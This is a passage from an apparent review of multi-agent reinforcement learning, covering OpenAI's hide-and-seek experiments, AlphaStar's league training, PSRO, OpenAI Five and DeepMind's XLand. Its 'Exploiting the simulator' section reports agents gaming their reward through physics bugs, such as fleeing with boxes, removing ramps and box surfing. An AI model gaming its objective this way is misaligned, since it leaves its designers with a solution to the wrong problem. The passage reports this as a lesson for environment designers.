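Reaching ramp defence took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, and 34 hours on OpenAI's computing cluster. The paper's account of the stages gives a somewhat lower figure of 110 million games. A person playing one game a minute without a break would need about 250 years to play 132.3 million. Box defence took more than three times as many games as ramp defence.

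Training depended heavily on batch size, the amount of experience the algorithm uses to calculate each update. The standard size was 64,000. OpenAI reported that larger batches greatly reduced training time, while the number of games needed stayed about the same for any size from 32,000 up. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed.

The stages also depended on the design of the arena. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation between games, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes just ran away, using a box as a shield. Learning took many more games if each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or if the arena contained too few long boxes. Tool use also emerged in several variants of the game with other objects and objectives, so competition can evidently produce it in more than one setting.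 But the designers had to supply a setting in which the agents were likely enough to discover it by chance.

Kanitscheider, one of the original researchers, later worked with Edwards to measure how much these results depend on chance. They used a simplified arena with a single room in one corner and enlarged it from 6 to 9 metres across. This made a seeker less likely to push a ramp against a barricade by accident and discover what it does. They trained agents repeatedly from different random starting points. The seekers learned to use ramps in only 60% of the runs, and the hiders learned to defend against ramps in 25%.

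They then added a "teacher", a third learning program that chose where the boxes and ramps would start. One version was rewarded when the agents' value function predicted the result badly, which suggests that the agents still had something to learn from that arrangement. With this teacher, the agents reached both ramp use and ramp defence in every run. Another version looked for arrangements on which two value functions disagreed. With that one, the agents reached ramp use in every run and ramp defence in 89%. The agents still learned from competition, but much more reliably when another program arranged useful situations for them, which supports Clune's argument that the environment has to change as well as the opponent.

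In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a small example to explain why useful situations can be so rare. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the first player earns a reward only by winning every round. A draw or a loss ends the game. If both play at random, the first player earns the reward on average once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If the players can instead start at the last round, learn that, then start one round earlier, and so on, the number of games they need grows in proportion to n rather than 3ⁿ.

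Their method applies the same idea to hide-and-seek by restarting many games from situations the agents have already visited, more often choosing those where the agents' forecasts are changing quickly or disagree. For instance, while the hiders are learning to build, it often starts them inside the room near the box. In the simplified arena, agents trained this way needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play to go through the first four stages.

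The most direct replication is by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), whose paper *SRL* describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. Yi Wu, another of the original researchers, took part, so it is not fully independent. The team used the original environment, network and training settings and reproduced the progression to ramp defence up to five times faster. None of the existing open-source systems they tried could handle training on this scale. Doubling the size of the playing area almost doubled the time needed to reach ramp defence on the same hardware. Their largest experiment used more than 15,000 processor cores.

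A smaller attempt provides much weaker evidence. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly, rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows, and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. The hiders learned to barricade themselves, but they were directly rewarded for behaviour that agents in the original experiment discovered without such a reward. The paper also reports that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the comparison is wrong because the original figure is the number of games, each 240 steps long.

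Simulation has become much faster since 2019. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment to run at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 31.7 billion steps would take less than five hours, not counting the time needed to train the networks. Simulating this game is therefore no longer a serious obstacle, though a richer world would take more computation per step and might need many more steps.

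### Competition compared with curiosity

An agent can also learn without an external task if it is rewarded for novelty. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation, or curiosity. In the count-based form, the agent records how often it has visited each state and gets more reward for states it has visited less often. A common formula makes the reward proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of the reward of the first.

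How agents explore when rewarded for reaching new states depends on what counts as a state. Baker and colleagues began with a single agent and counted only the positions of the boxes, so the agent had to move boxes to reach a new state, and it did. They then added the boxes' rotation and speed, and finally counted everything that one to three agents could observe. They also tested random network distillation, which treats a state as new if one network is bad at predicting another network's response to it. As the description of the state grew, the agents did fewer interesting things with the objects, since they could make their observations new just by wandering around.

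OpenAI concluded that competition is the more promising way to produce skills that people would recognise as useful, especially in larger environments. This is plausible, because boxes can be rearranged in countless ways but only a few of them help against an opponent. However, the comparison favours hide-and-seek, because the researchers judged behaviour partly by how purposeful it looked, and the curious agents had no reason to hide from anyone. The comparison shows that competition directs exploration. Baker and colleagues ran five further tests to examine whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere.

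### Five tests of transfer

Each test gave a single agent a new task in the same kind of simulated world. To compare starting points, the researchers trained three networks on each task: one already trained at hide-and-seek, one already trained by count-based exploration, and one with random parameters.

In *object counting*, the agent stays in one place while boxes move out of sight to its left or right, and it has to predict how many went each way. The hide-and-seek network did slightly worse than the count-based one.

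In *lock and return*, the agent must find a box, lock it and go back to its starting point, which it has to remember. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both alternatives on this task.

*Sequential lock* has several boxes in different rooms, and the agent must lock them in a certain order without being told the order. It has to remember which boxes it has already tried. The hide-and-seek network again had a slight advantage.

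*Construction from a blueprint* requires the agent to move boxes onto marked sites, and the hide-and-seek network was slightly ahead here too.

In *shelter construction*, the agent has to surround a cylinder with boxes. The hide-and-seek network had trained on hundreds of millions of games, in many of which the agents built shelters, but it learned this task slightly more slowly than the new network and eventually did only as well.

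Baker and colleagues blame "entangled" skills. In hide-and-seek, an agent moves boxes when it is a hider, seekers are about to come, and the arena has certain gaps to fill. The network may have learned these things together, leaving no separate box-moving skill that training could apply to a new purpose. They suspect the small gains came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving and remembering its surroundings, whereas the other tests required it to reuse whole skills.

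The tests were also run on copies of the network saved at different stages of hide-and-seek training. Later copies did better on the memory and navigation tasks. Performance on the two building tasks had no clear relation to the amount of training, although building had changed more visibly than any other behavior in the game.

These results count against the claim of generality. The new tasks used the same physics and kinds of objects as the original game, so they were much closer to it than driving or writing would be, but the gains were still small. OpenAI hoped that agents would develop more reusable skills in more varied environments, where they would have to use each skill in many contexts. DeepMind's XLand project later tested that idea, including on hide-and-seek, which its agents had never practised.

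Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked, in comments to Quanta Magazine, whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The five tests suggest that hide-and-seek mostly fitted its agents to one niche. Igor Mordatch, one of the original researchers, conceded that although the agents' behaviour looked human, their knowledge might not be organised in a human way.

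### Teamwork with a shared reward

Hiders on the same team learned to divide the work, often bringing separate boxes to a building site, which matters when the preparation phase is short. Baker and colleagues found that two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more. This gain from coordination is modest for two or three times as many agents. The number of boxes in the arena also limits how many a team can lock.

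The experiment made this kind of cooperation easy in two ways. All the hiders received the same reward, so none could gain at the team's expense by leaving the work to the others. They also shared one policy, so each had in effect learned alongside copies of itself. The results therefore show cooperative skill among familiar partners with identical interests, but they don't show how a hider would work with a stranger, which researchers have studied in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy.

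The game is essentially zero-sum between the teams, and the skills from the third stage on mostly exploit the other team's weaknesses. The seekers learned to take advantage of shelters without roofs, and the hiders learned that seekers couldn't reach them without a ramp. But the agents developed these responses over millions of games. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a seeker could work out how to get into an unfamiliar type of shelter within a single game.

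### Exploiting the simulator

The agents also found weaknesses in the simulated physics. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several cases. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it forever. Other hiders removed ramps from the arena by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

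These behaviors exploit weaknesses in the environment rather than in a co-player, so they are not exploitative skill as defined earlier, but the same search for reward produces both. An agent learns only that one action led to more reward than another, so it cannot tell a clever use of a ramp from a programming error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the case to illustrate why designing an environment is often an iterative process, in which researchers fix one exploit and the agents find the next. Competition between co-players supplies tasks that researchers would otherwise have to design, but somebody still has to check that the agents are solving the intended problem.

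Box surfing is partly a product of the simulator, which lets agents move by applying a force to their own bodies even when they are not touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box, holds it and pushes itself forward therefore takes the box along. A person on a crate could not do this, because they would have to push backwards on the crate to move forward. The fifth stage depends on this unrealistic feature, and the sixth is a response to the fifth, so the first four stages are better evidence for OpenAI's description of the behaviour as physically grounded.

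The researchers also had to decide which unexpected behaviours to keep. They treated endless running as a fault and penalised it, but left box surfing in and counted it as a new strategy. Both decisions were reasonable, but they mean the sequence of six stages reflects human judgement as well as competition between the agents.

### Where the race ends

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their game's strategy space is bounded and that the agents would probably not go beyond the six stages. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing left to use. The simplified arena has known Nash equilibrium policies, and Chen and colleagues measured how many samples their agents needed to reach them. When the agents reach an equilibrium, the autocurriculum stops producing new challenges. Hide-and-seek therefore has the same limit as Go in the original argument, although its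 players can alter their surroundings.

Experts disagreed from the start about how much the result added. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he was "rather skeptical about its usefulness" and saw no groundbreaking methods. Self-play had already produced unexpected strategies in the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Mordatch replied that the hide-and-seek agents had more room to grow because they had learned to use tools as well as to win. Both have a point. The learning method was standard by the paper's own account, but the use of movable objects made the successive challenges unusually easy to see. Danny Lange of the games company Unity Technologies wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder. They could not do so in this arena, where they can move and lock objects but not make new ones.

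*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, controlled by a pretrained model that already had general knowledge. After playing, the agents reflected on the game and revised written playbooks of tactics. They developed tool strategies resembling the milestones of the 2019 experiment without its long period of random exploration. Competition still gave them reasons to revise their tactics, but they did not have to learn from scratch what a ramp or a barrier is for.

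## StarCraft II: training against a league of opponents

A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, like the rock-paper-scissors learner that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new version of that learner beats the one before it, but every third version is rock, however long training lasts.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, makes each new version the best response to the average of all earlier versions, not just to the latest. Let r, p and s be the numbers of earlier versions that chose rock, paper and scissors. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its total score against this history is r − s. Scissors scores p − r, and rock scores s − p. After one rock, the best choice is paper. After one rock and one paper, paper scores 1, scissors 0 and rock −1, so the program chooses paper again. Paper and scissors are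 then tied at 1. If the program breaks ties by switching moves, it plays scissors for three rounds, then rock for three, then paper for three, and so on. The counts never differ by more than 2, so after 300 rounds each move's share is within one percentage point of a third.

In fictitious play, the average of the versions approaches the Nash equilibrium, but the latest version still plays a single move and is easy to beat.

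StarCraft II, a war game by Blizzard Entertainment, is full of such circles, because most types of army have a counter, which has a counter of its own. Each player commands one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army and sees only what is near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with some 10²⁶ possibilities at each step. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about its StarCraft program, even fictitious play did not produce strong agents. The company instead trained its agents in a "league", a maintained population of opponents in which some agents specialise in exposing the weaknesses of others.

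### How the league worked

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar's training in full. Its network first learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From time to time, each learning agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a future opponent. By the end, there were almost 900 of these copies.

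Twelve agents learned at once. Each race had one main agent, the program that would face human players. A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against frozen copies of agents from the whole league. The other 15% were against former main agents that it could no longer beat and exploiters that it had done poorly against.

Each race also had a main exploiter, which trained only against the main agents. It could succeed with a single trick that the main agents could not handle, even if it was not good at StarCraft in general. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or its training time ran out, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset it to the network trained only to imitate humans, so that it could search for a different weakness.

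Finally, each race had two league exploiters, which trained against frozen copies of every kind of agent. They looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. A league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset each time it added a copy, while main agents were never reset.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by attacking the flaws in their game. Exploiters have that effect, but they are rewarded only for winning. The designers arranged the league so that an exploiter's narrow skill at exploiting one opponent would make that opponent more robust.

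### Choosing which opponents to face

Plain fictitious play gives every past version an equal chance of selection. This wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. It also gives little weight to a rare but devastating strategy, which might belong to one player in 900. AlphaStar therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets opponent B with probability

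f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate and a larger p concentrates the games more heavily on hard opponents.

The paper does not give a value for p. An open-source reimplementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses p = 2 for main agents. If an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents, the squared weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays about 1% of its games against the first opponent, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. An opponent that the agent always beats would have a weight of zero, so the agent would never play it.

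This focuses training more on improving the agent's worst result than its average result. But an agent may learn little from opponents that beat it almost every time. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the system could instead use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. The same three opponents would then play 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

### Results against people

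AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matching service. It saw the map through a camera view like a human player's and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The final agents won 61 of 90 games against strong opponents and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. They ranked above 99.8% of rated players on the European server.

The version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human players had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. After league training, AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the project team, had a rating of about 6,336, so AlphaStar was at the level of strong professionals but did not clearly surpass them.

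The training record also supports the claim that progress accumulated. At each stage, Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium among all the players so far. It gave most of its weight to recent players, which would not happen if old strategies kept becoming effective again. One player that joined on day 20 had lost all its weight to newer ones by day 25. The main agents also improved against opponents outside the league that followed hand-chosen strategies.

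The main agents became steadily stronger and largely escaped rock-paper-scissors cycles. The team counted about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone.

AlphaStar's human opponents on Battle.net did not know whom they were playing and had little chance to study it. The games therefore did not test whether a determined opponent could find a lasting weakness, as researchers later did with finished Go programs, and the paper acknowledges that they do not measure exploitation under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

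### What the exploiters and the human games contributed

The researchers also trained reduced versions of the system to see which parts mattered. These experiments used one map, only Protoss players and a limited number of training steps. The table gives the Elo rating of each version. Each row after the second adds something to the version in the row above.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
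| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| Plus a penalty for departing from human-like actions | 1,400 |
| Plus rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, while the full use of human data added 1,391. Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" computer player, which was rated 418.

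Reinforcement learning that started from imitation gained only 84 points until the researchers added a penalty and extra rewards to keep the agent close to human play. Without these, agents tend to abandon strategies that are hard to execute. For instance, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the long, precise sequence of actions that makes aircraft useful. The agent learns this sequence by imitating human games, and the penalty and rewards discourage it from abandoning what it learned.

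The team also compared ways to choose opponents. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents, while fictitious play reached only 1,143. Agents trained by plain self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat some of their past versions, a weakness that barely affected their Elo rating. Against the past version that gave it the most trouble, an agent won on average 46% of games with plain self-play and 71% with the mixture.

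### A general recipe for training against populations

Two years before AlphaStar, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It repeats four steps:

1. Play the existing policies against each other and record the results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents.
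3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning as an approximate best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The choice of mixture determines the method. Putting all the weight on the latest policy produces the endless cycle of best responses, and weighting all policies equally produces fictitious play. A third option is to weight them by the Nash equilibrium of the current table. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that contains only rock then adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the population adds scissors next. Once it contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the search ends because nothing can beat that mixture. AlphaStar's league belongs to the same family of methods, but it trains different kinds of agent against different mixtures.

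Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents trained without a population depend on their training partners. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in small mazes, repeated the training from different random starting points, and then paired agents from separate runs. On three maps, these new pairs earned 34%, 63% and 72% less combined reward than agents that had trained together. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were only 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. An agent that trains with one co-player adapts to that co-player's habits, so some of its apparent general skill disappears when the co-player changes.

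In a simplified form of poker, agents trained with the population method also won more from fixed, weaker opponents than agents trained with a neural version of fictitious play. However, the fictitious-play agents eventually became harder to exploit. Exploiting other players' mistakes and avoiding one's own are partly separate skills, even in a zero-sum game.

### Separating strength from style

AlphaStar's designers wanted agents that improve against everyone, but a non-transitive game may have no best agent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by proving that any symmetric zero-sum game between two agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result is the difference between the two agents' ratings, while in the cyclic part each agent's wins and losses average out to zero.

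Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3 points, and A draws with C. If each player's match against itself counts as a draw, A's average margin is 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. The differences between these averages predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Subtracting the predictions from the actual results leaves A beating B by 2, B beating C by 2 and C beating A by 2, which is a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle.

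Self-play makes progress only on the transitive part of a game. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose improving the population of agents as a whole, so that it contains more of the game's effective styles.

Their method trains each useful agent against the opponents it already beats or draws with, so that the agent amplifies its strengths and ignores its weaknesses. They tested it on two highly cyclic games. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. Their method produced the strongest populations in both games. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent alone. When they counted every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the other population methods in Blotto, so just keeping old versions provided much of the benefit there.

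Balduzzi and colleagues argue that training agents on their weaknesses reduces diversity, since training rock to beat paper makes it more like scissors. AlphaStar's training repeatedly sent agents back to their hardest opponents, but it had a different goal. DeepMind needed one robust agent per race, and such an agent has to deal with its weaknesses. AlphaStar's exploiters kept the population diverse because they could specialise without defending themselves against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the risk that specialisation fills a population with agents whose tricks each work against a single opponent, so that the population keeps growing without learning much that is useful elsewhere.

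### How many opponents does a learner need?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the answer depends on how skilled the learner already is. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of strategies at that strength that beat each other in cycles. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

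The middle can contain an enormous number of strategies. In a long game, players can signal to each other through their early moves while either side can still win, so one can construct strategies that recognise their opponent and then win or lose according to a prearranged list. If each player can send n bits in this way, the game contains a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies. For Go, the cycle has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would play these strategies on purpose, but there are too many to train against them all.

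The theory then predicts how large a population must be. Suppose a game has four layers that contain, from strongest to weakest, 1, 3, 10 and 4 strategies. Every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. At each step, training finds a strategy that beats the entire population and replaces an old member with it. A population that starts in the bottom layer needs ten members to guarantee progress, because it has to get through the layer of ten. One that starts in the layer of three needs only three members, because once it contains all three strategies of that layer, any strategy that beats them all must come from the layer above. If it contains only one, the new strategy may come from the same layer, and training can cycle forever.

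Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on samples of roughly 1,000 agents per game, in games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategies. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same shape in games between people and put the critical size at about 50. Some artificial games do not fit this pattern. In Blotto, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing with skill.

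The prediction is hard to use in advance, because nobody can know the width of the widest layer without working through the whole game. Real games also don't have such tidy layers. For example, the cyclic attack beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, even though a novice can beat the attack. The spinning top is most useful for explaining why methods like the league work.

It also gives a second reason why human games helped AlphaStar so much. Imitation starts an agent well above the middle of the spinning top, where there are fewer styles to cover, so a league of manageable size can be enough. In this picture, prior knowledge and a large population partly substitute for each other.

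The narrowing supports the autocurriculum argument in one way, because progress becomes more transitive as agents improve, which helps skills accumulate. But it also weakens the argument by leaving co-players fewer distinct styles to confront each other with, which is why Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues looked for compounding innovation outside two-player zero-sum games.

### OpenAI Five: self-play without human games

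In April 2019 the program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The program trained without exploiters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Each time it beat a past version, that version became less likely to be chosen again, so it spent little time on versions it could easily beat.

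It also learned without any records of human play, so imitation is not always necessary in a complex video game. But the researchers supplied knowledge in other ways. They used their familiarity with the game to choose rewards for intermediate results, such as collecting resources. The heroes bought items according to hand-written rules, and the program could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes. Training took ten months. Berner and colleagues carried the same network through more than twenty changes to its design or to the game, because restarting each time would have cost too much. With further training, the agent could therefore keep its skill when the game changed slightly.

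OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a test that AlphaStar's anonymous games did not provide. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, though the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. This is good evidence of robustness against casual attackers, but weaker evidence of robustness against an opponent with months to prepare or the means to train an attacking program.

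Copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team, and the copies received almost identical information. Like the hiders in hide-and-seek, they worked with familiar partners toward a common goal.

### What the human data mean for the route claim

AlphaStar provides evidence that a population of opponents can turn a competent player into an excellent one. The claim that learning among co-players can reach general intelligence with feasible resources requires more than this. In StarCraft, human games supplied most of the variety that the league refined. Even the exploiters depended on those games, because after each reset they started again from the network trained to imitate human players. DeepMind wrote that there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge, even with a strong league.

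This is a problem for what Leibo and colleagues called "exploration by exploitation", the idea that adapting co-players push an agent into situations it would not have sought. A co-player can do this only after it has found a strategy that works. If nobody in the population can use aircraft well, nobody has to learn to defend against them. Competition is good at moving agents from one skill to a similar one, but it does not help much when the next useful skill takes thousands of correct actions to reach.

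However, the run without human data was short and had no exploiters, so it is limited evidence that a full league would have failed to learn from scratch. Learning from scratch had already worked in Go, where AlphaGo began with human games and AlphaGo Zero then surpassed it without them. But AlphaGo Zero could search ahead using the exact rules, whereas AlphaStar used no search and could not see most of what its opponent was doing.

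More varied environments may also reduce the need for human examples. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that agents trained to drive through self-play on 100 maps scored 0.60 without human data and 0.72 with 30 minutes of it. With 1,000 maps, they scored 0.87 without human data. This suggests that human data matter most when environments vary little, but the result may not carry over to StarCraft, which requires a long, precise build-up that driving does not.

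Imitation is an easy shortcut where good records of human play exist, and StarCraft has unusually good ones. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark for learning from recorded games, reports about 20 million public replays. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation method suits only domains with many human demonstrations. An autocurriculum that depends on imitation can take agents somewhat beyond what people do, but it has little to start from in domains without human records.

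The league needed a lot of computation even with this help. Each of the twelve learning agents used 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, or about 46 processor-years for all twelve, plus thousands of ordinary processor cores to run the games. Zhang and colleagues note that using three types of agent adds significantly to the computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to train a similar league with fewer resources. A single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days with AlphaStar's settings. Shorter periods left the exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved.

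All this computation produced agents for a single game. AlphaStar used a separate network for each race, and the researchers did not test whether its skills transferred to anything outside StarCraft. They describe the training methods as general, which is reasonable, but the experiment provides no evidence that training in a league makes the agents themselves more general.

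## XLand: training one agent on many generated games

AlphaZero, AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents each practised a single game, so their training gave them little reason to develop skills that work elsewhere. In July 2021 DeepMind instead trained one agent on hundreds of thousands of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, the 3D simulator DeepMind built to generate these games.

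### How XLand builds a task

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a walled arena of tiles at different heights, joined by ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A program arranges the tiles and objects, and even an arena of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other "tags" an object or player, removing it for three seconds and returning it to its starting point.

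The game gives each player a goal, which the program builds from predicates, statements that are either true or false. Examples are "I am holding the yellow sphere" and "the black cube is on the red floor". The program can negate predicates and join them with "and" or "or". For example, a player might have to either hold the purple sphere while near the yellow one or see an opponent. A player earns one point for every step at which its goal is true, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate per player: "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider. With about 200 predicates to choose from, and goals that have three alternatives of three predicates each, XLand can express more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

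These games range from pure cooperation to pure competition. Stooke and colleagues place a game on this scale by listing every combination of true and false predicates. Suppose one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to be near the yellow pyramid. These two predicates give four combinations. Both players earn a reward in one of the three combinations where at least one player does, so the game's cooperativeness is 1/3. Cooperativeness is 1 when the players' goals are identical and 0 when they are opposite.

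The co-players include a policy that never moves, a policy that acts at random, and agents from earlier training. The agent sees the world through first-person images and knows its own goal, but not the other players' goals. Co-players can change what a task requires. If one co-player always takes the purple sphere, the agent should pursue the yellow one. If another tags the agent on sight, the agent needs to stay hidden or tag it first.

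### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a given agent anything. Before training on a new task, the system therefore tests the agent on it ten times and does the same with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
2. The agent reliably does better than the random policy.
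3. The random policy does badly.

With the paper's example thresholds, the system would reject a task if random actions earned 5 points on average, if the agent failed to beat them by 2 points in any of its ten attempts, or if the agent earned more than 450 points in any attempt.

The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. As the agents improved, this process selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer alternatives, even though the three conditions refer only to scores.

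### Five generations and a score that favours breadth

DeepMind trained five generations of agents. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. The first two generations had an unusual reward that encouraged exploration. Once an agent had achieved its goal, it earned its next reward by undoing it, then achieving it again, and so on. With the ordinary reward, an agent may learn to leave objects alone, because moving one could end a situation that is earning points.

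Agents are difficult to compare across so many games, because 50 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Stooke and colleagues first divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable one, which they calculate from a Nash equilibrium among trained agents. They then order each agent's scores from lowest to highest and compare the percentiles from 0 to 50, rather than the averages, which can hide complete failures. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every one of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more. Suppose agent A scores 100% on two-fifths of the games and zero on the rest, while agent B scores 40% on all of them. Both average 40%, but B is better because it scores 40% at every percentile from 0 to 50, where A scores zero.

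### Results on unfamiliar games

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion training steps. The main test used 1,678 new combinations of game and world, each with seven different co-players.

The best agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and the researchers found that the others were impossible even for humans. This is a low bar because a single point out of 900 is enough, so the percentiles are more informative. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference value derived from a fixed set of earlier agents, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%.

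The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and excluded them from training. In capture the flag, the fourth-generation agent often got lost on the way back with its opponent's cube, while the fifth-generation agent usually returned to base. In hide-and-seek, the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker when hiding, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform, and followed closely behind the hider when seeking. These behaviours are simpler than the shelter-building that OpenAI's agents learned, but those agents had practised hide-and-seek for hundreds of millions of games. The XLand agent had only played related games, such as ones in which it had to see a player who was pursuing a different goal.

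Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on individual hand-designed tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum 900 points. A new network trained for the same number of steps earned 9% and got no reward on most of the tasks. In OpenAI's transfer tests, practice at hide-and-seek had given small gains or none. XLand is the first case here with substantial evidence for the claim of generality, and it supports OpenAI's suspicion that reusable skills require varied training.

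The transfer was still between tasks with the same controls, physics, objects and predicates. The agent also failed when a test broke a pattern that had held throughout training. No training world contained a pit without an exit, and when the researchers put one between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there.

### Trial and error

In one test, the agent had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together and rearranged them repeatedly until it reached the solution after about 50 seconds, then stopped moving them. The agent does not observe its reward during a game, so it must have recognised from the images that it had reached the goal.

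In another test, the target was on a higher floor and there was no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the floor, froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to disturb its surroundings when it has no better option. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviours often look accidental, although they occur consistently. Even a blind habit of disturbing things is useful across many tasks, but it takes much less understanding than working out that a slab can serve as a ramp.

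### AdA: learning a new task in a few attempts

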